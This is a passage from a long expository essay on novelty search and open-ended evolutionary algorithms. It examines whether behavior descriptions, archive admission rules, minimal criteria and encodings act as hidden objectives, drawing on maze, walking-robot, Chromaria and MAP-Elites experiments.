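He argues against the second branch by saying that nobody should have expected a uniform distribution. Uniform distributions seldom describe physical or biological systems well, and clustering needs no special explanation, since similar causes often have similar effects.

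Dembski and Marks defend their uniform baseline with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities are treated as equally likely when we know nothing about them. Häggström had already answered a version of this defence with a thought experiment. He imagined sampling 1,000 widely separated pairs of neighbouring sequences and finding that fitness is nearly equal within each pair but varies widely between pairs. Anyone would conclude that the landscape is clustered, but a person who started from the uniform assumption could not, because under that assumption the values already seen give no information about the rest. The assumption all but rules out clustering and then makes it impossible to learn otherwise, so it isn't neutral. Häggström made the point again in 2007 in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption*, a direct reply to Dembski and Marks.

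The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English (2015) point out in *Fitness surfaces and searches* that the later theorem's "searches" include processes that ignore fitness and even processes that move towards lower fitness, so good searches are rare among them for uninteresting reasons. They imagine an organism with 1,000 DNA letters and 3,000 neighbouring sequences that each differ by one letter. At each step, the organism moves to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its current sequence. After one step, its chance of having reached the fittest possible sequence is about 3,001 times that of one random guess, on any fitness surface.

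This part of their reply is weaker than it looks, because some active information reflects only the number of guesses made. To take that step, the creature has to examine 3,001 sequences, and 3,001 different random guesses would do just as well. Dembski and Marks's own formula gives a blind search about log₂(*Q*) bits of active information for making *Q* guesses, so 1,024 blind guesses have about 10 bits even though the guesser has no information about the target.

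Felsenstein and English's other point, about smooth surfaces, still holds after the correction. In 49 steps the creature examines about 147,000 sequences, and making that many random guesses would multiply the chance of success by about 147,000. On the smoothest possible surface, the creature can reach the top from any of 1.2 × 10^107 starting points, which multiplies its chance by that number instead, so almost all of the gain comes from the surface's structure. They attribute smoothness in nature to ordinary physics, in which distant parts interact only weakly, and they leave the question of where the laws of physics came from to cosmologists.

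### A bias is not yet a target

These replies work less well for software than for nature, because a person wrote the maze, the robot and the encoding, while the physics of DNA does not require a designer. Dembski and Marks are right that programmers supply information to their searches. An open-ended program therefore doesn't start from nothing, but this leaves open what the supplied information is about.

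Dembski and Marks mention that one can crack a safe by knowing something about its combination, such as that the digits are odd, or by knowing how locks work and listening to the tumblers. The first kind of information is about a target and is useless on a safe with a different combination, while the second would help with any combination. Their formula measures both in the same unit and adds them, so one can't tell from a high score which kind a search has had.

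The formula is more useful when applied to many targets instead of one. In an imaginary maze with ten zones, 91 percent of all possible controllers leave the robot in the starting zone and 1 percent end in each of the others. A search that spreads its robots evenly puts 10 percent in every zone. Its active information is log₂(0.10/0.01), or 3.3 bits, for each of the nine far zones and −3.2 bits for the starting zone. A search rigged to reach zone 7 every time has 6.6 bits for zone 7 and no chance of reaching any other. Both searches reach zone 7 more often than randomly chosen controllers would, but the even search does so because it is biased against the starting zone, not because zone 7 is its target.

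Lehman and Stanley write that Picbreeder's encoding has no bias towards particular classes of images. That may be true of classes such as faces and cars even if the encoding strongly favors some kinds of pattern.

In practice, a built-in preference can be hard to distinguish from a hidden objective. An engineer might adjust the time limit, sensors and mutation rate until novelty search finds a maze's exit, without ever including the exit in the selection rule. The tuned settings would then contain information specific to that exit. Moving the exit would reveal this, because the success rate would fall. Lehman and Stanley's 360 random mazes partly provide such a check, since nobody could have tuned the method to each maze separately.

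## How the description of behavior steers novelty search

The behavior description is the part of novelty search that needs the most human judgment. It determines which robots count as alike, and therefore which ones breed. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen call the measure for comparing behaviors the most crucial aspect of the method in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015). If novelty search has a hidden objective, the behavior description is a natural place to look for it.

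### From a run to a score

Written as a formula, the novelty score of a robot *x* is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbors in the archive and the current population:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*,

where *μᵢ* is the *i*th nearest neighbor, and dist compares two behavior descriptions, each stored as a list of numbers.

The value of *k* doesn't seem to need careful tuning. Gomes and colleagues tried six values between 1 and 199 in six mazes. The value most researchers use, *k* = 15, did best or about as well as the best with every kind of archive they tested.

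The choice of features can reverse the ranking of robots. Suppose the archive is still empty, *k* is 2, and the population has four robots. The table lists their end positions, in meters east and north of the start, and how many times each robot hit a wall.

| Robot | End position | Distances to two nearest | Score | Wall collisions | Differences from two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
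| A | (0, 0) | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 15, 16 | 15.5 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3, 5 | 4 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| C | (4, 0) | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| D | (4, 6) | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |

D is the most novel robot when behavior is described by end position, and A, which finished where it started, is the least. Describing behavior by wall collisions exactly reverses the order, with A first because no other robot crashed nearly as often. The program therefore breeds from robots that get around the maze if it compares end positions, but from A if it compares collisions. Squaring the distances, as Lehman and Stanley did in their maze, doesn't change either order.

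### The maze results

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, using two mazes with dead ends near the exit. They ran each search 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run. In the easier maze, both searches succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the other search about 56,000. To reach the exit of the harder maze, a robot first has to go through areas far from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 runs, and the search that rewarded closeness solved it in 3. Picking parents at random solved it in 4, so closeness to the exit was no better a guide there than chance.

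For the 360 random mazes, Lehman and Stanley used a robot controlled by a small program instead of a neural network. The program was built from commands such as "turn left" and "move forward" and from checks for a wall ahead. They made each maze by repeatedly dividing an empty space with walls that had one gap each, and placed the start and the exit at random. Novelty search again outperformed the other methods, and it also gained more from extra generations.

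Both experiments described a robot by its end position. In the two hand-built mazes, a robot succeeded if it ended within five units of the exit, so the description gave the search a considerable hint by recording the same quantity that the goal test used. *Quality Diversity* (2016), a study of searches that look for a good example of every kind of behavior, uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which finding new behaviors also tends to improve performance. It gives end position in a maze as an example of high alignment, because a robot that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually stop at the exit.

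The hint can't explain the gap between 39 and 3, because the search for the exit had it too. That search also based its score on the end position, along with the exit's location, which the novelty score never uses. But the hint might explain why novelty search reached the exit at all.

### Changing what counts as the same behavior

Lehman and Stanley tested this in the harder maze by changing the description. They first made it much longer, recording the robot's position up to 200 times per run, which gives up to 400 numbers. The search still solved the maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed, even though the number of possible behaviors grows exponentially with the length of the description.

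They suggest that starting from small networks protects the search from erratic wandering, which usually takes a large network. Novelty search did tend to find small networks. In the easier maze, its solutions averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the search aimed at the exit.

The 400-number result is good evidence that novelty search doesn't need a description reduced to exactly what the goal test checks, but it doesn't show that the search can work without that information. The 400 numbers still include the positions at the end of the run, and if walls channel a robot's path, its position at one moment is a good predictor of where it will be later.

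Next, they made the description coarser by dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from 2 by 2 squares to about 17 million by 17 million, and only the two coarsest made the search noticeably worse. With the worst, a 4 by 4 grid, the search needed about 117,000 robots on average, roughly three times the usual number. The search therefore needs only a very rough record of where each robot stopped.

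The most revealing test described each robot only by its distance from the exit, which is as close to the goal score as a description can be. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, which was better than goal-based search but far worse than novelty search using end position. When only distance matters, all robots on a circle around the exit count as the same, so a robot on the right route can fail to count as new because another robot ended in a dead end at the same distance.

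This result fits poorly with the idea of alignment. *Quality Diversity* suggests that in an aligned description, each behavior should go with a narrow range of performance, and neighboring behaviors should be able to reach similar performance. Distance from the exit meets both conditions perfectly, yet it was a poor description. End position seems to work so well because it distinguishes between places that lead to different parts of the maze.

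The result also matters for tasks that have no equivalent of end position. One is pole balancing, a standard control problem. *Searching for Novelty in Pole Balancing* (Huang, Shorten and Nitschke, 2015) applied novelty search to it. Engineers usually score a controller by how long it keeps the pole up. A description that recorded only this time would duplicate the goal score, as distance from the exit did in the maze, and might fail for the same reason.

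How much the end position helps also depends on the walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, novelty search solved it in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for the search aimed at the exit. The description hadn't changed, but a robot could now score well by driving into the empty space outside.

Gomes and colleagues always described behavior by the robot's end position, but varied the maze and the rest of the algorithm. The share of the space that a robot could skip on its way to the exit ranged from about 30 percent in their version of the hard maze to 99.5 percent in an open one. Across all six mazes, methods that rewarded both novelty and closeness to the exit had the highest success rates, and two of them did significantly better than novelty alone. So an explicit objective can still help even when the description is closely related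 to the goal.

### Which differences matter

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, asked which candidates a description of behavior should treat as the same. Their answer depends on the probability that a candidate's descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations, which one can in principle calculate. If two candidates have the same probabilities, they are equally promising, and exploring both wastes effort. If the probabilities differ a lot, treating the candidates as the same may cause the search to neglect the better one.

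Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this idea on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the search starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner. When they described each candidate by its cell, the search reached the goal after about 63,000 evaluations on average. They then "folded" the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that each cell counted as the same behavior as its mirror image, which is equally far from the goal. The average fell to about 27,000.

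With the grid folded along the other diagonal, the search found the goal in only 6 of 70 runs, each limited to two million evaluations. This fold lays the goal corner on top of the starting corner, so a candidate that gets close to the goal looks like the ones the search began with and scores low on novelty. The size of the behavior space can't explain the difference in success rate, because both folds leave the same number of distinct behaviors.

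Irrelevant features in the description also hurt the search. In the same experiment, each candidate had three extra points that did not affect success. When the description included two of them, 21 of 70 runs failed to find the goal, and when it included all three, 29 failed.

In the robot mazes, Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two descriptions of behavior: the robot's end position and a list of eight positions along its path. The choice of description made no significant difference in Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, and end position did better in the easier one. To their surprise, end position did much worse in a new star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. They speculate that robots with quite different controllers got stuck in the same corridors, so end position hid differences that mattered for their offspring.

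These comparisons weaken the argument based on the 400-number description, because that test used only the harder maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that a robot's positions at different times were strongly correlated in that maze, so recording more of them added little new information. In the easier maze, the correlation was lower, and search performed worse with the longer description.

They find it ironic that novelty search ignores fitness, yet choosing a good description for it takes prior knowledge closely tied to fitness. They add that finding such a description may in general be as hard as solving the original problem. But they say the designer needs less knowledge than she would for a carefully shaped fitness function, because she has to know which features affect success but not how. In the maze, she has to know that location matters, but she doesn't need to know the route.

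### The walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's second experiment, with the two-legged robot, is harder because most random controllers fall over. Over 50 runs, the best walkers bred for novelty averaged 4.04 meters, and those bred for distance averaged 2.88. The novelty runs also varied much more. Only three of the 50 distance runs produced a walker that went more than four meters.

Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position once per second for 15 seconds, so the description had 30 numbers. The objective-based score used only the distance from start to finish. Novelty search therefore had information about the timing of the walk that the objective-based search lacked. They defend this by arguing that adding such information to the objective would have favored a particular style of walking, while novelty search remains "entirely agnostic" about what is good or bad.

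However, one detail makes the description less agnostic than that. The program stored the square of the robot's displacement from the start, with a plus or minus sign for direction. Lehman and Stanley did this to match the objective-based score, which was also a square. Squaring stretches the behavior space at long distances. Two robots that end 1 and 2 meters out along the same line have squared displacements of 1 and 4, which differ by 3. At 5 and 6 meters, the squares are 25 and 36, which differ by 11. The novelty measure then squares these differences, giving 9 and 121, so the same one-meter gap counts about 13 times as much for the robots that walked farther.

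The description therefore made it easier for robots that traveled far to be novel, and traveling far was the experimenters' objective. This doesn't mean that the squaring caused novelty search to win. A robot still got no reward for repeating a long walk that others had already made, and the search that rewarded distance directly did worse.

### Descriptions meant for any task

Lehman and Stanley advise researchers to fit the measure to each domain. Raisbeck and colleagues argue that this makes it almost impossible to separate the algorithm's contribution from those of the problem and the practitioner. A success in the maze might then show only that the practitioner knew how to describe mazes. The folded grids partly support this argument, since the same algorithm did very well or very badly depending on a choice made before the run.

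The obvious remedy is a description that doesn't depend on the task, and Raisbeck and colleagues review several. Some researchers describe behavior as the sequence of states an agent passes through, or of the computer's memory contents while a game is running. Comparing agents by their raw actions still requires someone to choose the situations in which to compare them, and it can count two robots as different because they would act differently in a situation that neither ever meets.

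Lehman and Stanley themselves mention a universal distance that Gomez proposed in 2009, which rests on the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity. An ordinary file compressor gives a practical approximation. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of the record of one run, and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of two records joined together, the distance is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

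Suppose two records compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they share a lot of structure, the joined record might compress to 130 bytes, giving a distance of 0.25. If they have nothing in common, the joined record takes about 220 bytes, and the distance is 1.

With a compression-based distance, the designer doesn't have to decide whether location matters more than collisions, but still has to choose what to record. The distance can also favor erratic behavior, even if the designer chose it to avoid favoring any particular behavior. Two runs with no pattern in them share nothing that a compressor could use, so they are about as far apart as possible. Once the regular ways of moving are in the archive, a robot that moves erratically can keep scoring near the maximum.

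A system can also learn a description of behavior through training. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen begin by criticizing the practice of designing the features by hand. When the system learns the features, people still choose what it learns them from.

### Applying the three tests

In all the maze and walking experiments, someone wrote the description of behavior before the run, and it stayed the same while the archive grew.

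Whether novelty search favors a region that one could name in advance depends on how behavior is described. Describing it by end position doesn't favor the exit over an equally empty corner, and the resulting bias against controllers that barely move would help with almost any exit. But with the grid folded along the wrong diagonal, anyone who knew about the fold could have predicted that the search would neglect the corner with the goal. A description can evidently steer a search toward or away from a particular place, even though the novelty formula doesn't include any location.

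A search with a very coarse description of behavior, such as which of four grid squares a robot ends in, soon runs out of new behaviors. A search that records exact end positions never quite runs out, because there is always another gap to fill between archive entries. A hundred entries spread evenly over a room of 10 by 10 meters are about a meter apart, and 10,000 are still about 10 centimeters apart. What the archive does over such a long run also depends on its admission rule. Lehman and Stanley accept that the search could continue in this way indefinitely, but they call the results underwhelming, because each new robot only crosses the maze and stops somewhere slightly different. In practice, a search based on end position in an enclosed maze stops finding meaningfully new behaviors long before the formula stops assigning novelty scores.

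By these tests, end position in an enclosed maze is a limit on the search rather than a hidden objective. The description of the walking robot comes closer to being one. It was fixed, it used squared displacements that enlarged the differences between long walks, and the distance a robot could walk in 15 seconds was limited. Repeating the experiment with plain displacements would show how much of the 1.16-meter advantage came from the description.

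## What archives and admission rules select for

The behavior description determines which robots count as different, and the admission rule determines which of them the program stores in the archive. Each stored robot lowers the novelty scores of later robots that behave like it, so the rule influences the search for the rest of the run. The rule is also the basis for critics' most exact account of a hidden objective, in which the search's "true goal", as Wiegand calls it, is a well-spread archive.

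### Covers and packings

Suppose robots can stop anywhere along a 10-meter corridor. With *k* set to 1 and an archive threshold of 1.5 meters, a robot enters the archive only if it stops more than 1.5 meters from every stop already there. Once the archive holds stops at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 meters, no other robot can enter, because every point in the corridor is within a meter of one of them.

A set of entries is an *ε-cover* of a space if every point in the space is less than *ε* from some entry. It is an *ε-packing* if every two entries are more than 2*ε* apart. The five stops are an ε-cover for any *ε* above 1 meter and an ε-packing for any *ε* below 1 meter. Covers get better as *ε* shrinks, because the holes between entries are smaller, while packings get better as *ε* grows, because fewer entries are near-duplicates. An *ε-net* is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, and the five stops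 form one for *ε* = 1.5 meters.

The admission rule builds such a net without anyone planning where the entries go. It admits a robot only if it stopped more than 1.5 meters from every earlier entry, so all entries are more than 1.5 meters apart. The archive is full only when no point in the corridor is more than 1.5 meters from its nearest entry. The rule doesn't determine which net results. Stops at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 meters also fill the corridor, and they share no entries with the first archive. A full archive can have anywhere from four to seven entries.

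Novelty search normally averages over several neighbors, which loosens the packing. With *k* at 2 and entries at 0 and 5 meters, a robot that stops at 5.1 meters has an average distance of 2.6 and gets in, although it stopped almost exactly where an earlier one did. Bowman and Grindrod (2022) note in *Desperately Searching for Something* that averaging can violate the packing requirement for this reason.

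### Do archives converge?

In *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search*, Wiegand (2020) studied a simplified version of novelty search that draws its parents at random from the archive. The archive's coverage and packing of the space both improved over time, and the archive could converge even in an unbounded space. Most versions of novelty search keep a separate population of parents, so Wiegand added one in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*.

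His candidates there were lists of five numbers of any size, with no robots. A mutation added a small random amount to each number, and a list entered the archive if its average distance to the three nearest entries exceeded 0.45. He ran seven versions with different population sizes and one without a population, 50 times each, for 500 generations. He treated a version as converged once his estimate of the cover fell below his estimate of the packing. All seven versions with a population converged within 500 generations, and the version without one took longer. He concluded that earlier descriptions of novelty search as "divergent" are not always valid.

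A packing is defined by the distance between its two closest entries, but Wiegand estimated it as half the *largest* distance between any two entries, which measures how wide the archive is. He took a rising packing and a flat cover to mean that the program was only adding entries inside the area it had already enclosed. Such entries can't increase the largest distance, so if he computed the measure as he describes it, the archive was still spreading outward when he counted it as converged.

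Wiegand's program also chose parents by their distance from their siblings and ignored the archive, which in standard novelty search pushes new generations away from places that earlier ones visited. It compared the lists of numbers directly, so every list's offspring landed about equally far from it. In a maze, by contrast, a small change to a robot's controller can send the robot to the other end or make no difference. Wiegand says the choice of space doesn't affect whether an objective exists, which is reasonable, but it does affect how soon a search stalls. His experiments therefore support the claim that the archive has a describable goal more strongly than the claim that ordinary novelty search soon reaches it.

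Bowman and Grindrod built an archive from strings of 16 binary digits, counting the distance between two strings as the number of places where they differ. The archive filled up with 478 of the 65,536 possible strings, each differing from all the others in at least four places. The last few were hard to find by random mutation, and Bowman and Grindrod say checking all the remaining strings one by one would have been more efficient.

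In an unlimited plane, the archive was still growing at 3,000 entries, but more and more slowly. The program picked parents at random from the whole archive, and a growing share of them lay in the interior with neighbors on all sides. If an archive fills a disc evenly, about 19 percent of its entries lie within one unit of the edge when the radius is 10, but only about 2 percent do when the radius is 100. Picking parents from the most recent entries sped up growth, although too strong a preference for recent entries left gaps in the interior. The slowdown therefore comes largely from how the program picks parents, since the admission rule would have accepted new entries forever.

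Even a bounded space may never fill up if it has enough dimensions. The description of the walking robot had 30 numbers. If each could vary independently over a range wide enough for seven entries, the archive could hold at least 7^30 entries, which is more than 10^25. A real robot can't produce most of those combinations, but no run would get through even a tiny fraction of them. Bowman and Grindrod point out that with infinitely many dimensions, one can always add another entry equally far from all the existing ones, even inside a ball of radius 1.

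### Even sampling

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, claim instead that in the long run novelty search acts like uniform random search in the behavior space, so that a robot is equally likely to end up anywhere it can reach. They find this interesting because the program can only affect behaviors indirectly, by altering controllers, and the relation between controllers and behaviors is complex.

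Uniform random search can leave gaps, so it doesn't reliably build a net. If ten robots stop at random places in the 10-meter corridor, any given one-meter stretch has a 35 percent chance of being empty. Bowman and Grindrod think a method with a memory of past results should do better.

On either account, the search favors no region within the behavior space, but what counts as even depends on how behavior is described. Suppose robots walk in a straight line for up to 6 meters. If the description uses squared distance, as the walking robot's does, and the search samples it evenly, half of the robots will walk more than 4.2 meters. If the search samples plain distance evenly instead, only 29 percent will.

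### What happens after the space is covered

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) found that novelty search keeps favoring evolvable candidates even after it has reached every part of the space. A candidate is more *evolvable* if its mutated offspring reach more of the space and spread more evenly over it. They measured this by making up to 5,000 extra offspring of each candidate and keeping those offspring out of the search.

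One study compared five ways of selecting candidates in three simulated tasks: a simple mathematical problem, Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, and a robot arm that pushes a ball. Two versions of novelty search, one archiving the most novel offspring and the other archiving random ones, kept evolvability high for all 1,000 generations. Evolvability was lower when candidates were selected for closeness to a goal or at random. The fifth method rewarded candidates for ending up far outside the area already explored. Once this search reached the limits of the space, evolvability fell, because offspring that stayed at the edge did best.

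Doncieux and colleagues attribute the difference to uneven coverage. Even after the population has covered a space, some areas always have fewer robots than others, so novelty search keeps sending the population back to them. Robots whose offspring behave very differently from them are more likely to have descendants in the next sparse area. In the experiments, the novelty searches did replace their robots quickly, and the new robots behaved very differently from their parents.

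To test this explanation, they stopped a run, replaced the population with random robots, and from then on scored novelty only against the behaviors recorded before the restart. Evolvability stayed low, but it soon recovered when they restarted a run the same way and let the record keep changing. Freezing the record makes the novelty score *ρ*(*x*, *A*) a fixed function of the candidate alone, like a score for a target. This supports Lehman and Stanley's view that a changing score leads to a different kind of search, even though its formula never changes.

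The result has exceptions. Evolvability was lower under novelty search than under search for a goal in Lehman and Stanley's experiments with two-legged robots, and in a maze study by Shorten and Nitschke with narrow corridors and only 25 robots. Doncieux and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that most mutations in those tasks produced robots that fell or crashed, leaving few that could move from one novel area to another. Ferigo and colleagues also concluded that evolvability depends heavily on the algorithm, according to the summary of their work in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023).

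Novelty search thus selects for evolvability, which its score doesn't measure. Evolvability resembles a hidden objective in that someone who understood the mechanism could predict this selection before the run. But the selection doesn't lead the search to any particular behavior, because evolvable robots are useful for reaching almost any behavior. The preference for evolvable robots also comes from returning to behaviors the search has already visited, so a population can stay highly evolvable without finding anything a person would call new. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021), which proposes a version of novelty search without an archive, treats a tendency to cycle as a fault and offers ways to measure its causes.

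### An objective for the archive as a whole

One can write Wiegand's goal as a function that measures how well a whole archive covers and packs the space. Novelty search, at least in its simplified forms, tends to improve that measure. Bowman and Grindrod, who are sympathetic to novelty search, call coverage and packing its "meta-objectives".

This only partly supports the critics, because the function doesn't favor any region smaller than the whole space. The two archives in the corridor were both complete, yet they had no stop in common. A surveyor mapping an island has a goal and can finish, but she isn't heading for any particular spot. Lehman and Stanley would have had less to object to if critics had said only that novelty search resembles surveying.

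The critics have a stronger case on whether the search can run out. Lehman and Stanley argue that a search ends once it reaches its goal, and in a small space with a fixed threshold, that argument applies to their own archive. The archive then limits the search, as end position did in an enclosed maze. How soon the search reaches that limit depends on the size of the space and the threshold, both of which the designer chose.

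### Pass or fail

Other systems admit candidates by a minimal criterion instead of a distance. Lehman and Stanley added one to novelty search in 2010 because novelty search alone can waste effort on behaviors unrelated to the task. A robot that failed the criterion got no credit for being novel. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search aimed at the exit.

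A minimal criterion is a fitness function *c*(*x*) that equals 1 if the candidate passes and 0 if it fails. Minimal criteria novelty search in effect scores a robot by *c*(*x*) × *ρ*(*x*, *A*), where *ρ*(*x*, *A*) is the novelty score. The candidates that pass form a region that someone can specify before the run, and that region is narrower than everything the encoding can express, since otherwise the criterion would exclude nothing. In this respect, a minimal criterion looks more like a hidden objective than the novelty score does.

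Plain novelty search rarely found the exit in the maze without an outer wall. A designer could replace the missing wall with a criterion that requires every robot to stay within the maze's old outline. Walls don't usually count as objectives, so it would be odd to call the same restriction an objective just because the admission rule now imposes it.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, point out that the first organism must already meet the criterion, or nothing could ever reproduce. The search therefore starts at the highest possible value of *c* and can't improve on it. A program can use a score for closeness to an exit to choose which of two failed robots to breed from, but *c* has one value for all failures and another for all successes. It limits where the search can go without favoring any direction within that limit. Soros and Stanley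 value this because organisms are evaluated but not compared with each other, so a promising one can't lose its place to a rival with a better score.

This reply is correct about individuals, but it doesn't account for families. Suppose two families of organisms are equally large, and 80 percent of one family's offspring pass the criterion while 40 percent of the other's do. If each generation replaces the last, the more reliable family outnumbers the other by 32 to 1 after five generations. Every survivor has the same value of *c*, yet the population has moved toward organisms whose offspring are more likely to pass. If places are limited, a family that might have produced interesting descendants can die out. Soros and Stanley come close to saying this when they describe fitness in nature as an "emergent byproduct" of the criterion for reproducing.

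### Creating new ways to pass

A criterion that stays the same could also restrict a search to variations on its first solution. Soros and Stanley try to avoid this with the second of four conditions that they think any open-ended evolution must meet:

1. Organisms must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and meeting it must take some real interaction with the world.
2. New organisms must create new opportunities for others to meet it.
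3. Organisms must themselves decide where and how they interact with the world.
4. The possible size and complexity of organisms must have no limit in principle.

The paper's example of the second condition is the giraffe, which couldn't have evolved before there were trees. The criterion becomes *c*(*x*, *W*), where *W* is the world as earlier organisms have left it. The criterion itself stays fixed, but the set of organisms that pass it keeps changing, so nobody can name that set before the run.

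They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a flat artificial world of colored pixels. Each creature starts at the center and has up to 200 time steps to find a place whose colors resemble its own. It gets one attempt to "plant" itself there. If it succeeds, it stays in the world permanently and eventually has offspring. At the start, only the colored borders are suitable, but later creatures can plant on the bodies of earlier ones. Each creature has one evolving network that draws its body and another that steers it. Creatures don't compete, and those that have planted take turns reproducing.

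Soros and Stanley ran ten normal worlds and ten control worlds for 50,000 reproductions each, half with magenta and blue borders and half with cyan and blue. In the control worlds, creatures couldn't sense each other, so bodies offered no new places to plant. Every normal world developed new colors and new planting places, and none of the control worlds did. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal worlds. The average variance was 1,273 in the normal cyan worlds and 380 in their controls, and 1,579 in the normal magenta worlds and 625 in theirs.

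The experiment shows that the second condition matters in Chromaria, but the result was close to guaranteed, because creatures that can plant only at the border will naturally take less varied paths. Soros and Stanley concede that the outcome "makes sense" and present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how to test such conditions. They didn't run a version without the minimal criterion, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the criterion itself is necessary.

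Chromaria's supply of new opportunities also seems to be finite. Soros and Stanley call the possible color matches unlimited, but the planting rule sorts every pixel into one of eight colors and compares only the proportions. A creature can plant if the differences between its proportions and those of the ground add up to less than 1. Since each set of proportions adds up to 1, a creature passes whenever more than half of its coloring overlaps with the ground's. For example, an entirely magenta creature can plant on ground that is 60 percent magenta and 40 percent blue. Only a limited number of color mixes can therefore all fail to match one another, which in the terms used for archives is a finite packing. Once that limit is reached, creatures could still evolve new bodies and routes, but not new kinds of color match.

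All the normal magenta worlds developed rings, with mostly black creatures around the center, though they started with no black creatures. Soros and Stanley say that nobody could necessarily have predicted this, and they ask why the black ring seems inevitable. The planting rule doesn't refer to rings or favor black, so the cause probably lies in how the rule combines with the starting point, the layout of the world and the encoding. A critic could predict a black ring in the next magenta run, then change the border colors or the starting creature to see whether it disappears. That would be much better evidence of a hidden preference than the fact that someone wrote the planting rule.

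The strictness of the criterion also matters. If it is trivial, organisms can degenerate into uninteresting forms, and if it is too strict, few paths remain open. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, treat strictness as one of the factors that control how fast and how open-endedly a world evolves. A designer who never wrote down a criterion may still have set a strict one, because the criterion can be implicit, such as having enough energy to survive. They warn that designers can easily overlook strictness in such worlds.

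### Mazes and robots that test each other

Brant and Stanley (2017) dropped both the behavior description and the archive in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*. Their program breeds mazes and maze robots at the same time. A robot may reproduce if it can solve at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current robot can solve it. A single run produced many different, increasingly complex mazes and many different routes through them.

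This removes two of the parts that critics suspect most, and each criterion depends on a population that keeps changing. Nobody has to specify in advance which mazes are worth solving, but the rule also doesn't favor hard mazes over easy ones. A robot that can solve only the simplest maze is allowed to reproduce as long as that maze survives, and its success keeps the maze eligible. The rising complexity must come partly from elsewhere, such as mutations that add walls to initially simple mazes. POET, a later system that breeds obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, does reject courses that are too easy.

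By the three tests, the rule in Brant and Stanley's system is fixed, but it specifies no region beyond mazes that at least one robot in the population can solve. Whether the system can run out of new mazes depends on how large and complicated the encoding allows them to become. If it allowed only a few hundred mazes, the robots would eventually solve them all, and candidates would continue to meet both criteria without being new.

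### The best candidate in each cell

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses a score, but only to compare candidates that behave similarly. It divides the behavior space into cells and stores one candidate per cell. A new candidate enters if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. The program picks parents for new candidates from the stored ones. In the corridor, with one cell per meter and a score for using little energy, a robot that stops at 9.5 meters never competes with one that stops at 2.5, however much energy either robot uses.

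MAP-Elites protects candidates that novelty search may lose. In novelty search, a two-legged robot that can barely walk loses its novelty as soon as others walk like it, and it may leave the population before it produces useful offspring. MAP-Elites keeps that robot until it finds a better one for the same cell. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that this might help in the tasks where novelty search failed to produce evolvable robots.

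MAP-Elites also comes much closer to having an objective in the critics' sense, though not a hidden one, since the designer writes the score openly. The score is fixed, and we know in advance that a finished archive would contain the best possible candidate for every cell. With a grid of 50 by 50 cells and scores between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 2,500, and nothing further can enter once every cell holds its best candidate.

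The score determines whether MAP-Elites favors one working robot over another in the same cell. If every working robot scores 1, every other robot scores 0, and only working robots may enter the archive, MAP-Elites keeps the first working robot it finds in each cell, because no later one can score higher. The archive then roughly covers the behaviors that working robots can produce.

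## How encodings and environment generators limit what can be found

Brant and Stanley's mazes can keep getting harder only while the encoding can represent harder mazes. No archive or admission rule can make up for a poor encoding, because a program can't select a maze that its encoding can't represent. Systems that generate their own tasks therefore depend heavily on how they encode those tasks.

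### What an encoding can express and what it makes easy

An encoding has no description for some candidates, and it places others so many mutations from the starting point that no search of realistic length reaches them.

Suppose an obstacle course has ten stumps, and each mutation changes one stored number by 0.2 meters. One encoding stores the ten heights separately. Another stores a shared height plus a correction for each stump. Both can express the same courses, but getting from flat ground to ten 2-meter stumps takes at least 100 mutations in the first encoding and only 10 in the second. A course with a single 2-meter stump takes 10 in either. The second encoding therefore makes courses with stumps of equal height easier to reach.

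*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) describes the same effect in biological terms. A map turns the genotype, which is the stored description, into the phenotype, which is the resulting body or behavior. Depending on the map, a small change in the genotype can produce a large change in the phenotype, and the same series of mutations can lead to quite different phenotypes. The world's physical laws are part of the map, so changing them in a simulator also changes what the search can easily reach.

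### Kinds of novelty

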